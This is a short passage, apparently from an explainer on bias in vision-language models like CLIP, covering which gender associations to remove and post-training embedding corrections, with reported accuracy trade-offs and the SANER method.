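The builder also has to decide which concepts to balance. Removing the link between gender and "surgeon" makes sense, but doing the same for "father" would damage the model. *CLIP the Bias* deliberately leaves open which associations are acceptable.

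### Corrections after training

Users can also reduce bias in a finished model, but this can lower accuracy or remove information they want. One method subtracts gender from the text embeddings. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) found in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* that this method lowered one model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *SANER* that an image generator using it drew women only 58% of the time when the prompt asked for them. Their own method, also called SANER, adjusts the embeddings of gender-neutral text but preserves gender in text that states it. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points but left some bias.
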